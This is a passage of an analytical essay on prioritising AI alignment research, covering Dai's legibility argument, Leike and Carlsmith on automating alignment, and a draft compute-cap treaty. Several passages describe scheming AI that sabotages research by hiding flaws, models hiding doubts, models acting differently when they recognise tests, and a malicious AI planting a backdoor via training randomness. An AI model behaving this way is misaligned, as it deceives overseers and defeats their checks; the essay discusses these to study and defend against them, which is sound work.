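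The employer in the model sets the whole bonus and can choose zero, but a government controls only part of it, because customers and investors already pay AI developers for scored work. If they pay $60 per unit, a regulator who adds nothing leaves the bonus at $60. Bringing it down to zero would take a tax or restriction worth $60, and otherwise the regulator can only try to offset it by funding the unscored work. A regulator also deals with an industry rather than one worker with limited hours. Money for measurable safety research might attract people who would otherwise have built more capable systems, in which case unscored safety research would lose no one. The model gives a government good reason not to add to what the market already pays for scored work, but it doesn't show that paying for measurable safety research does harm.

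### Feedback that is safe to collect

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the employer can't score one of the tasks. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin explains why alignment research may be such a task when capabilities research is not. He says the note contains very little that is novel. He focuses on feedback on outcomes, where researchers try something, observe what happens and adjust.

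Such feedback often becomes more dangerous as it becomes more direct. Doctors would learn most about a new drug by giving it to patients, but, as Griffin puts it, "the patient is already dead if the drug fails". Testing the drug on cells in a petri dish hurts nobody, but the cells may not respond as a patient would.

Developers who want economically productive AI can start with benchmarks and move fairly gradually to more direct tests that carry more financial and legal risk. Even an irresponsible company could probably run the riskiest tests several times and learn from them. These tests also help with fuzzy tasks. Nobody can easily score a document about company culture, but a firm can eventually see whether its profits rise. Likewise, researchers may argue about whether an idea for improving a model is good, but if it is, benchmark results should eventually improve.

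In alignment, the equivalent of giving the drug to patients would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and correct it after the catastrophe. Asking experts whether alignment research looks good is closer to the petri dish, since it is safe but may not show whether the research works. Griffin doesn't claim that automating capabilities research is safe, and it might well produce a misaligned system, but the feedback along the way wouldn't cause the damage.

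If AI systems take over both kinds of research, capabilities research would improve quickly on good feedback while alignment research improved slowly on poor feedback. Alignment might then fail even if it was solvable in principle. Griffin adds that the two speeds can't strictly be compared, because progress in the two fields has no common unit. Researchers need to have solved alignment for a given level of capability before anyone builds a system at that level.

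The drug comparison also points to the weakest part of the argument. Drug companies have no test that is both fully direct and fully safe, but they still develop drugs that work. They move from cells to animals to small groups of volunteers, and they know from many earlier drugs how far to trust each stage. Alignment researchers can similarly test their methods on weaker models, but they have no earlier superintelligences from which to learn how well the results carry over. Griffin himself says that a core question is whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and reasonably direct feedback. If they can, much of the asymmetry disappears.

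### Problems that hold back a release

Griffin's concern is that alignment research will fall behind. Wei Dai worries that some successful safety research could make matters worse. He writes in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* that the idea came to him while he was trying to work out why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, when he had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. He realised that he wanted them to work on problems that few people see. His argument of November 2025 has four steps:

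1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or to allow its release, while safety problems they can see look unsolved.
2. They will probably go ahead despite unsolved problems that they can't see or don't understand.
3. Solving the visible problems therefore removes the reasons for waiting and brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the unseen problems.

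Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has solved the problems its leaders can see. If those problems take four years to solve and the unseen ones take seven, the company releases the system three years too early. If new researchers cut the four years to two, the release comes five years too early. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. He thinks making an unseen problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then have a reason to wait.

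When a reader asked for examples of visible problems, Dai named models that help terrorists build biological weapons or that openly express a wish for human extinction. He was reluctant to give examples of unseen ones, because people who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it, but he later listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that the power AI gives people might corrupt their values. Another is that AI may help attackers more than defenders, which would undermine plans to rely on defensive technology.

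Dai's argument is about how visible problems are rather than how measurable capabilities are, so it bears only indirectly on which capabilities should come first. Executives can easily understand a failed test, and a pass gives them an easy reason to go ahead. A government that funded measurable safety work would therefore often be paying to remove the obstacles that leaders take seriously. But leaders can also understand some problems that have no test, and they may ignore a bad test result if it doesn't threaten the business.

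Several commenters replied that leaders don't wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance that it had catastrophic safety problems. The Grok case is limited evidence, because customers who overlook a visible fault in a chatbot that can't do much damage might still refuse a system that could. Dai answered that he could restate his argument to cover only problems likely to hold back a release.

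This keeps the reasoning valid but makes the conclusion much narrower. If a company is going to release its system on the same date whatever happens, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without bringing the release forward. One commenter used Carlsmith's own job as an example. Carlsmith was going to work on Anthropic's model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that the company would slow down because of a poor spec, and concluded that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec.

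The same commenter argued that the best time to work on a problem is probably when it has become visible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments and test solutions. Dai had compared visible and unseen problems assuming that progress on both was equally easy. In practice, progress is usually easier on visible problems, although more people are already working on them.

Dai anticipated another objection, which he attributes to Christiano, that some visible problems are prerequisites for less visible ones. On this view, researchers who align current models with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback gain knowledge and skills they will need to align much stronger models. Dai doubts how promising this route is and would ask Christiano whether there are even less visible problems to work on. A commenter gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the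 main example of how progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. In the laboratory example, these two views correspond to scored work that adds 0.2 units of unscored work and scored work that takes 0.6 units away. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for alignment research, and Dai's conclusion depends heavily on the answer.

The value of making problems visible was less disputed. Making them visible helps even if Dai is wrong about release dates, because researchers and funders neglect problems they can't see. Commenters added that visibility comes in degrees, so trying to solve a half-understood problem can be a good way to help others understand it. Failed research on a visible problem may help too. If researchers keep finding that attackers can get past a model's safeguards, policymakers have better grounds for caution. One commenter suggested that someone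 could also join Anthropic to explain hidden problems to its employees, and Dai said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of this.

Dai also supports warning decision-makers more generally that important problems probably exist that neither they nor their advisers can see, so resolving the known problems is not enough to justify a risky decision. This is sensible, but a government would struggle to act on it. A regulator can ask a developer about a specific problem and tell when the developer has dealt with it. But a warning about unknown problems always applies, so someone would still have to decide how much delay it justifies.

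### The neglected ability

Dai's writing treats philosophical competence as the most important hard-to-measure ability, and he calls it still largely illegible and therefore neglected. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares AI's attempts at philosophy to the hands drawn by early image generators, which could produce beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers or two thumbs on one hand.

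Drawing hands and doing philosophy both suffer from a shortage of good training data. Good philosophy is a tiny share of the text that models learn from, and much of what people label "philosophy" is unhelpful. But developers could always photograph more hands, they understood the anatomy, and anyone could spot a mistake at a glance. Dai finds none of these advantages in philosophy. He expected them to make the problem with hands solvable, and he later added that image generators had become much better at drawing them. Philosophy also seemed more neglected to him, because fewer people were visibly trying to improve AI's philosophical reasoning than its drawings of hands, though he did not count them.

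One reader asked what would go wrong if AI systems remained poor philosophers. Dai gave three answers. First, efforts to use AI for alignment research would fail. Second, technology would keep advancing faster than people's wisdom about how to use it. Some groups might, for example, use AI to permanently lock in their current religious or political values to show their loyalty. Third, AI systems optimised for persuasion would make bad philosophical arguments that people had no defence against. The reader had compared bad philosophy to bad economic advice, which is also hard to recognise, and Dai replied that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies.

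The reader also doubted that the ability needed special attention, since models might learn it from existing philosophical writing and human feedback. The reader added that people wouldn't hand power to AI systems they knew to be incompetent, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. That comparison works only if people can recognise bad philosophy, which is the point in dispute. Dai said he was uncertain about many of these questions and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk.

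Carlsmith's January 2026 essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, connects philosophical ability more closely to alignment. Philosophers often propose a general principle, compare it with their intuitions about particular cases, and revise either until the two fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. An AI system needs to do something similar in situations unlike anything in its training. For instance, it may have learned what counts as manipulation between people, and then have to decide what counts as manipulation by a system that can predict a person's every reaction. Carlsmith acknowledges that philosophers can reach different equilibria. Examiners therefore have no single correct answer to mark against, even when the reasoning is good.

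Training for alignment could even weaken this ability, according to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. If developers reward a model for being certain that it should align with humans, the training may suppress reasoning that raises doubts about this. The model might also learn to hide its doubts, which would be a form of deception. If this conjecture is right, training could raise a model's score on an alignment test while damaging an ability that the test doesn't cover.

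Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons to be more optimistic. Philosophy needs no laboratories, so AI systems could do it quickly. Superintelligent systems could invent ways to make AI better at it. And AI could presumably imitate whatever allows humans to know anything about philosophy. The third reason is the strongest reply to Dai, since it suggests that models could at least match good human philosophers. The argument from speed is weaker. Philosophers don't have to wait for experiments, but they also have no experiments to show them when they are wrong, so a faster system could produce more mistakes as well as more insights.

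It may also be difficult to improve AI's philosophical competence faster than its other abilities. A commenter on Dai's list of problems wondered whether anyone could do so, because good philosophy requires precise reasoning, noticing one's own confusion and turning it into useful questions. These skills would make a model better at nearly everything, including AI research.

Dai doesn't expect a change of research priorities to be enough. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that without a pause in AI development, perhaps lasting several decades, at least one major risk will probably remain unsolved even if AI never takes over. His examples include the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious, the concentration of power, and manipulation by AI. He thinks people may be unable to resist such manipulation until they understand how philosophical reasoning works. For now, he asks more philosophers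 to explain these problems to AI researchers and decision-makers rather than try to solve them directly, which he thinks is very hard and probably not the best use of their time.

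## The case for starting with research that can be checked

Dai wants people to bring hidden problems into view now, but Jan Leike thinks researchers can leave many of the hardest problems until they have AI systems good enough to help. The title of his *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) borrows a business term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike proposes that researchers build an AI system capable enough to speed up alignment research and aligned well enough for them to use, rather than try to solve alignment once and for all. They would then work with it to align a stronger one.

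In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that this should be easier than aligning a general-purpose agent. The system wouldn't need to know much biology, set its own goals or connect to the internet. It also wouldn't compete with commercial products, so its developers could use safeguards that made it slower or more expensive. But they would have to examine its work closely, because a misaligned system could gain power through research that shapes the next generation of AI. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to carry out a version of this plan within four years, as Leike discussed in AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He has since moved to Anthropic.

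Carlsmith argues that the smaller goal of building an aligned AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could itself do alignment research. He thinks the smaller goal is much easier, because he expects a superintelligence to be harder to supervise and better at misleading the people who test it. For the same reason, he doubts that getting trustworthy research out of any AI is already most of the problem.

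### Three kinds of alignment research

Some alignment research falls into each of Carlsmith's three domains: number-go-up work, normal science and conceptual research. For example, a developer is doing number-go-up work when it measures how often a model flatters its users and trains the model to flatter them less.

In normal science, researchers might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then test whether a new method can detect it. They still have to interpret the result, but each interpretation predicts what further experiments will find. Carlsmith gives Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* as an example of this kind of work.

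Carlsmith gives Google DeepMind's overall approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence as an example of conceptual research. No experiment available today can show whether such an approach covers every important danger.

He attributes science's good record to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics, and notes that fields with less of either tend to struggle. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

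Carlsmith categorises research by whether it can be tested, not by the type of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Early proposals for having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge were mostly theoretical, and researchers could test such ideas only once models had improved.

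One commenter called the three domains a distraction and said that only the difference between easy and hard verification matters. Carlsmith agreed that this difference is what ultimately matters, but replied that people also need to know what makes verification easy. His answer is useful for policy because funders can sometimes make verification easier by paying for an experiment that turns a philosophical dispute into a scientific one.

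### From experiments to arguments

Carlsmith would start by automating empirical alignment research, which experiments can check, to the level of the best human experts. He expects the difficulties to resemble those in automating biology or physics, which companies have strong commercial reasons to solve. This first step depends on their solutions arriving before AI progress leaves no time for safety work. It also depends on developers finding enough good examples to train on, although alignment is a young field whose experts disagree about which existing work is good. Someone also has to do the tedious engineering that makes a model reliable at a particular job.

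The second step is to use these automated researchers to improve how people evaluate AI work. People can evaluate the output, perhaps by splitting it into parts or having AI systems debate it. They can also evaluate the process behind it, by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or by examining the model's internal workings.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes an experiment that automated researchers could run in large numbers. They insert a subtle flaw into a real answer from an AI system, then show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version without saying which. Some evaluators work alone and others have an AI assistant, so the researchers can measure how much the assistant improves detection. In related work at OpenAI, people who read criticisms written by a model found 50% more flaws in summaries.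 A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

This step assumes that a method that works on planted flaws will also work on the mistakes AI researchers actually make. Carlsmith admits that experiments are harder to design for subjects like philosophy, which have no agreed list of right answers. He also doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they worked on small pieces of the task and heard AI systems debate it. But the AI researchers he has in mind only need to match top human experts, so their evaluators wouldn't have to judge superhuman work.

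In the third step, people use the improved methods to automate conceptual research. In terms of the laboratory example, Carlsmith is betting that scored work makes unscored work easier. The bet fails if the experiments show that even the best evaluation methods don't help much with conceptual questions.

The plan also fails if people need major conceptual advances before they can build a trustworthy AI researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't, but one commenter disagreed and worried that hard work was being moved between the plan's "before" and "after" without anyone noticing. I think the difficulty lies in deciding whether the first automated researchers are safe to use. The plan can postpone much of the conceptual work, but this decision has to come first. Carlsmith accepts that it is partly a conceptual task, because it requires combining evidence from many experiments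 into one estimate of risk.

Sabotage could undermine all three steps, because a scheming AI might hide flaws in its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith considers several ways around this. The first AI systems to do this research might not scheme. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and if AI systems could do this research soon, they would probably resemble those models. Developers might also avoid giving AI systems long-term goals, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could use systems they don't trust, but only for research they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would look first at slowing AI development. If developers did try it, starting with experimental work would be safer than starting with philosophy, because they would be more likely to catch sabotage.

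### How far Claude had got by January 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports progress on the first step. At the beginning of 2025, he and his colleagues at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand. By January 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing almost all of it. Claude could also run standard procedures, such as testing a model or fine-tuning it on examples, mostly on its own. It did most of the reading of transcripts to see how models had behaved, and it had passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview.

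Claude was also auditing other models. In an automated audit, one AI agent puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike calls these audits a very imperfect alignment metric but the best one available, and Anthropic's models improved a great deal on it between May and November 2025.

He expects a human-level alignment researcher to emerge from many small improvements like these. Developers could then update their safeguards with each new model instead of facing a sudden jump. They could still understand the system's work, because alignment research is their own field.

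Leike concedes that fuzzy tasks, such as those requiring research taste, might become the bottleneck. His team spent much of its 2025 scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and he isn't sure why. He suggests training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and repeat the experiments behind them several times. The second approach would help most where computing power is cheap and good ideas are easy to recognise. But someone still has to decide which findings are interesting, and a reader replied that ordinary tasks such as writing code also involve fuzzy judgement.

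The evidence supports the first step of Carlsmith's sequence much better than the third. Most of what Claude had taken over was work that people could check fairly quickly. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This is a large share, but it suggests they still valued most of their human researchers more. Some of the safety margin in Leike's original plan had also gone. In 2022 he imagined a system with little agency that didn't need to run arbitrary code, but by 2026 Claude was running experiments mostly by itself.

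### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's plan depends on research being much easier for people to judge than to do. In his 2022 essay, he argues that judging is easier than doing in many areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play like professionals, and customers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. He acknowledges exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate.

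His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. If committees reject most papers, however, they would often agree by chance. For example, two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or about 62%, of their decisions. The reviewers do better than chance, but their agreement doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

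Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, even a human who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to find the solution again. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* feared the opposite problem, that arguments with hidden flaws would convince people too easily.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shares that fear. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it needed to be in ways he hadn't noticed. His neck might hurt for some time before he realised his chair, desk and screen were badly positioned. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults their customers don't notice, and he expects AI systems to deliver alignment research with faults that also go unnoticed.

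Several readers objected that Wentworth had shown only that checking isn't easy, while Leike's plan depends on it being easier than producing. Someone can tell that a chair is comfortable without knowing how to make one. Wentworth answered that a single property people can't verify, such as whether an AI is strategically deceiving them, can be enough to block the plan if their survival depends on that property. I think he is right about the decision to trust a powerful system. His argument is weaker against using AI to suggest experiments, because researchers can discard a bad suggestion.

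A disagreement about brain chemistry is a good test of both positions. A critic of Carlsmith's essay wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some studies found that it took about 1 millisecond, and others about 10. Repeating the experiments wouldn't settle the matter, because both results were reproducible. The critic argued that the shorter figure rested on a mistaken assumption, because the chemicals leave the gap between the cells quickly but the cells take longer to reabsorb them.

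Suppose a reviewer has to check a paper claiming that reabsorption takes 1 millisecond. If someone suggests that the experiment timed only how fast the gap clears, Leike's principle works well. The reviewer can look for evidence of where the chemicals go next, which is much easier than thinking of the mistake. Carlsmith similarly replied that scientists could plausibly test the explanation once an AI proposed it.

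If nobody suggests the mistake, Wentworth's worry applies, because the reviewer can check the calculations and repeat the experiment without finding anything wrong. The critic described the same problem with AI reviewers. He can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but he can't verify its claim that the paper looks fine. So checking a particular objection is easy compared with finding it, but checking that no serious objection remains may be harder than doing the research.

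Like the 1-millisecond experiment, an alignment audit may give a consistent score while measuring the wrong thing, in this case how a model behaves when it recognises a test. Leike's team could investigate this flaw only because they had thought of it. They removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned.

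Leike distinguishes two versions of his principle in the 2022 discussion. In the strong version, people can avoid accepting any bad alignment proposal without AI help, which he thinks is unlikely. In the weaker version, people are better at judging proposals than at producing them when they have the same AI assistants for both tasks. The weaker version is plausible if the assistants look hard for flaws and report what they find, but much less reassuring if they have a reason to hide flaws. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the backdoor.

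### What governments would need to provide

On this view, governments can support both measurable research and the harder kind, but they have to make sure that developers move on from the first to the second. Carlsmith thinks this will take time. Even with good automated researchers, he considers it extremely dangerous to rush through alignment work while AI capabilities are growing explosively. One commenter argued, much as Griffin does, that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Carlsmith thought this very possible and said that norms and laws would probably have to play an important role in slowing the least cautious developers.

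Safety researchers would also need a lot of computing power. If ordinary training produced scheming models, they might have to repeat the early stages of training many times to find out how to prevent it. They would want the same chips as the teams building the next product. A government could buy computing time for independent researchers, or require developers to reserve some for safety experiments.

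Funding should go mainly to evaluation methods that companies have little reason to develop themselves. Companies will pay for ways to check code and drug designs, and some of these methods may help with experimental alignment research. They have less reason to pay for better ways of judging a safety strategy. Learning how to check something can also take more work than producing it. One participant in the 2022 discussion guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes such a system secure.

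Governments could start by funding Leike's planted-flaw experiments on safety arguments, with experienced alignment researchers as the evaluators. They could also require any company that receives public money for automated safety research to spend a fixed share of that money on evaluation methods. Otherwise, a company rushing to release its next model may stop as soon as its own audit scores look good.

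## The case for limiting AI capability as a whole

Better evaluation methods help only if they are ready before the systems that need evaluating. Some researchers doubt they will be, and would limit AI capability as a whole until alignment research catches up.

Advocates of an overall limit doubt that regulators could sort abilities into dangerous and helpful ones in time. To prevent a dangerous model from existing, a rule has to apply before training, when nobody can say with confidence what the model will be able to do. Tests on the finished model give better information, but by then the developer may have a model that could cause a catastrophe or speed up work on its successor. Developers would also struggle to remove a skill as general as AI research. A limit on overall capability seems not to require regulators to judge individual abilities.

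Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this reasoning into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, and they want nobody to build it until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. They would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they settle for limiting computation because people can measure it in advance. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

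### What the treaty would cap

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer declares its code and data, uses only training methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Illegal |

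Scher and colleagues' main cap on training compute is a thousand times lower than the one Aguirre proposes. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it would have been illegal under their cap. They set the limit below the 2025 frontier to allow for better algorithms, and compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap.

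Governments would enforce the limits through chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Those chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore train modest models without monitoring, but would struggle to reach the cap in secret.

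Countries would have 120 days to find and register their larger clusters. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of jobs the operators had declared. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also restrict some chips to slow cables.

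A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could request an inspection. However, the council that approves inspections would at first include only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies and then on sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes, which the draft explicitly allows.

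### Why chips are easier to regulate than abilities

A textbook chapter on AI policy, *Governance Targets*, gives three requirements for a good target of regulation. Governments must be able to measure it and control it, and it must have a real effect on what AI systems can do. Compute meets the first two much better than algorithms or data. Anyone can copy a program, often without leaving a trace, but a company that wants another 10,000 chips has to buy them, house them and supply them with electricity. American and Chinese inspectors could agree on how many chips were in a building, even though they might disagree about whether a model was good at AI research.

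There are also few suppliers to watch. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. Two or three companies supply most of the chips' memory. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China is developing its own supply chain, but a chip industry would be much harder to hide than a research team.

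### What a compute cap misses

Compute meets the third requirement less well, because the same amount produces more ability each year. A compute cap is a measurable stand-in of the kind Christiano warned about, and developers would respond by getting more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP by using 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in nine days, while 10²⁴ FLOP would take them two years.

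The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across many small, scattered clusters. Sudden advances are a particular worry. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

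In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith is more doubtful about restricting algorithms. Drawing on the same 2024 research into algorithmic progress, he calculates that if the leading developer stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow algorithmic research, which relies on compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Ensuring that there were no secret projects anywhere would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely scary. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts it could do so for decades.

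A training cap also does not cover the compute people use after training. A finished model can often do better by reasoning for longer, or by writing many answers and keeping the best. As *Governance Targets* points out, these methods improve a model's abilities without adding to its training compute. Keeping the best answer works well when a program can identify it, so a cap that looks neutral between kinds of capability might let checkable abilities keep improving while judgement about safety evidence does not.

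Scher and colleagues would restrict research into new methods of this sort, but they say monitoring what people do with a finished model is much harder than detecting training. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. The work Claude had done for Leike's team by January 2026 makes that assumption look less reliable.

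Some specialised models, such as those for biology, might be dangerous at compute levels well below the usual thresholds. *Governance Targets* recommends compute thresholds mainly as a first screen, to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. When regulators examine those models, they are again judging abilities.

### What a halt has to allow

Carlsmith argues that the designers of a halt have to plan how people will use the time it gives them. He thinks the most important use is alignment research on real AI systems, with AI systems doing much of the work. A halt would have to leave enough compute and access to capable enough models for this research. It would also need a way to decide when developers may move to the next level of capability. Carlsmith pictures a series of such decisions, each with its own safety standard, rather than one long pause followed by a return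 to racing.

Scher and colleagues are much less hopeful about automating alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, stronger ones would be more dangerous, and people may be unable to trust either. But their draft treaty requires officials to choose between kinds of capability. Its technical body could allow training above the cap for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities its director considers safe. Research on particular applications would stay legal if it didn't advance general cognitive abilities. Officials could also test models trained within the limits, pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and lower the caps.

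Suppose researchers need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system that judges whether experiments show a model to be safe. The run is illegal unless officials accept it as safety work. Officials could reasonably refuse, because a system that can weigh conflicting experiments and notice a hidden assumption would also be useful for AI research in general. To decide, they would have to predict what else the system would learn, and the compute cap was attractive because it seemed to make such predictions unnecessary. A medical system that only reads X-rays would be much easier to approve, because its purpose is narrow and doctors can check its results. Cautious officials would probably approve mostly measurable capabilities, even though measurability is not a stated goal of the treaty.

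Governments would face the same difficulty when deciding whether to end the halt. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest is that alignment researchers first build a years-long record of solving problems in their field. They could do much of this work on older models and small new ones, but someone would still have to judge whether their methods would work on a far more capable system.

Carlsmith adds that a company can show its safety case to a neutral domestic regulator that keeps the company's methods secret, but rival countries have no regulator they both trust. If the United States had to show its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, American officials would assume that the methods would leak and help any secret Chinese project. A country might therefore withhold the evidence that inspectors most need.

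A halt could avoid many of these choices if nobody used the time to study AI systems. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to enhance human intelligence instead, so that smarter people could solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a halt is likely to last. The enhanced researchers might also have to work on real AI systems eventually.

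### When delay is worth its cost

A halt postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. If such a system could cure most diseases, the delay would lead to the deaths of people who might otherwise have lived. It might also protect civilisation from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

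Carlsmith roughly estimates that delaying superintelligence by another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years. His estimate allows for the possibility that safe superintelligence would eliminate both current deaths and the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the risk of such a catastrophe at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

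A simple version of the calculation shows why the answer depends on whose survival counts. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, s the risk if they wait a year, and b the background risk during that year. Waiting gives the better chance of survival if

(1 − b)(1 − s) > 1 − r

Suppose r is 20% and a year of research lowers it to 19.5%. Going ahead now gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting a year raises that chance to 80.42% for civilisation, with b at 0.1%, but lowers it to 79.90% for a person alive today, with b at 0.75%. A fall of half a percentage point in r would therefore justify the delay if the aim is to protect humanity's future, but not quite if it is to protect people alive today.

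In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who already exist and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. He uses a yearly death risk of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high. At that rate, research in the example would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points a year to justify delay. Carlsmith also gives much more weight to future generations, which favours a longer delay.

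Carlsmith's test assumes that everyone obeys the halt, that governments start and end it sensibly, and that it has no harmful side effects. He stresses that the real world is far from meeting these assumptions. Enforcing a halt could concentrate power dangerously, and democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes a common fear that a long ban would require a global police state. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, but they think the present course is worse, since it could leave control of superintelligence with ten people or fewer. Chips and better algorithms might also accumulate during a halt and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

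The background risks could also change. Existing AI systems might make engineered pandemics more likely, or help prevent them. Superintelligence might take years to make the world safer, in which case waiting for it would do less harm than the test assumes.

The fall from r to s is the hardest number to estimate. Governments can look up death rates, but nobody can measure how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Governments would have to estimate it from the same kind of evidence they would use in an overall safety assessment. Carlsmith warns against refusing to resume without a formal proof of safety, because every year of waiting has downsides. But the weaker the standard governments accept, the more they have to rely on somebody's judgement of the evidence.

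## How sharp the boundary is

A regulator approving a training run or an official writing a prize contract needs to know whether the ability in question is measurable. Passing a test suite is clearly easy to measure and judging a safety case is clearly hard, but many abilities fall in between. One AI safety researcher has compared dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The easy tasks resemble one another, but the hard ones are hard for different reasons, some of which are much easier to remove than others.

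### Why a result is hard to check

| Obstacle | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is expensive | Reading a proof of 1,000 pages | Money, or a program that checks proofs |
| The answer comes late | Forecasting an election four years away | Time |
| Experts disagree | Deciding whether a moral argument is sound | A more precise question, or sometimes an experiment |
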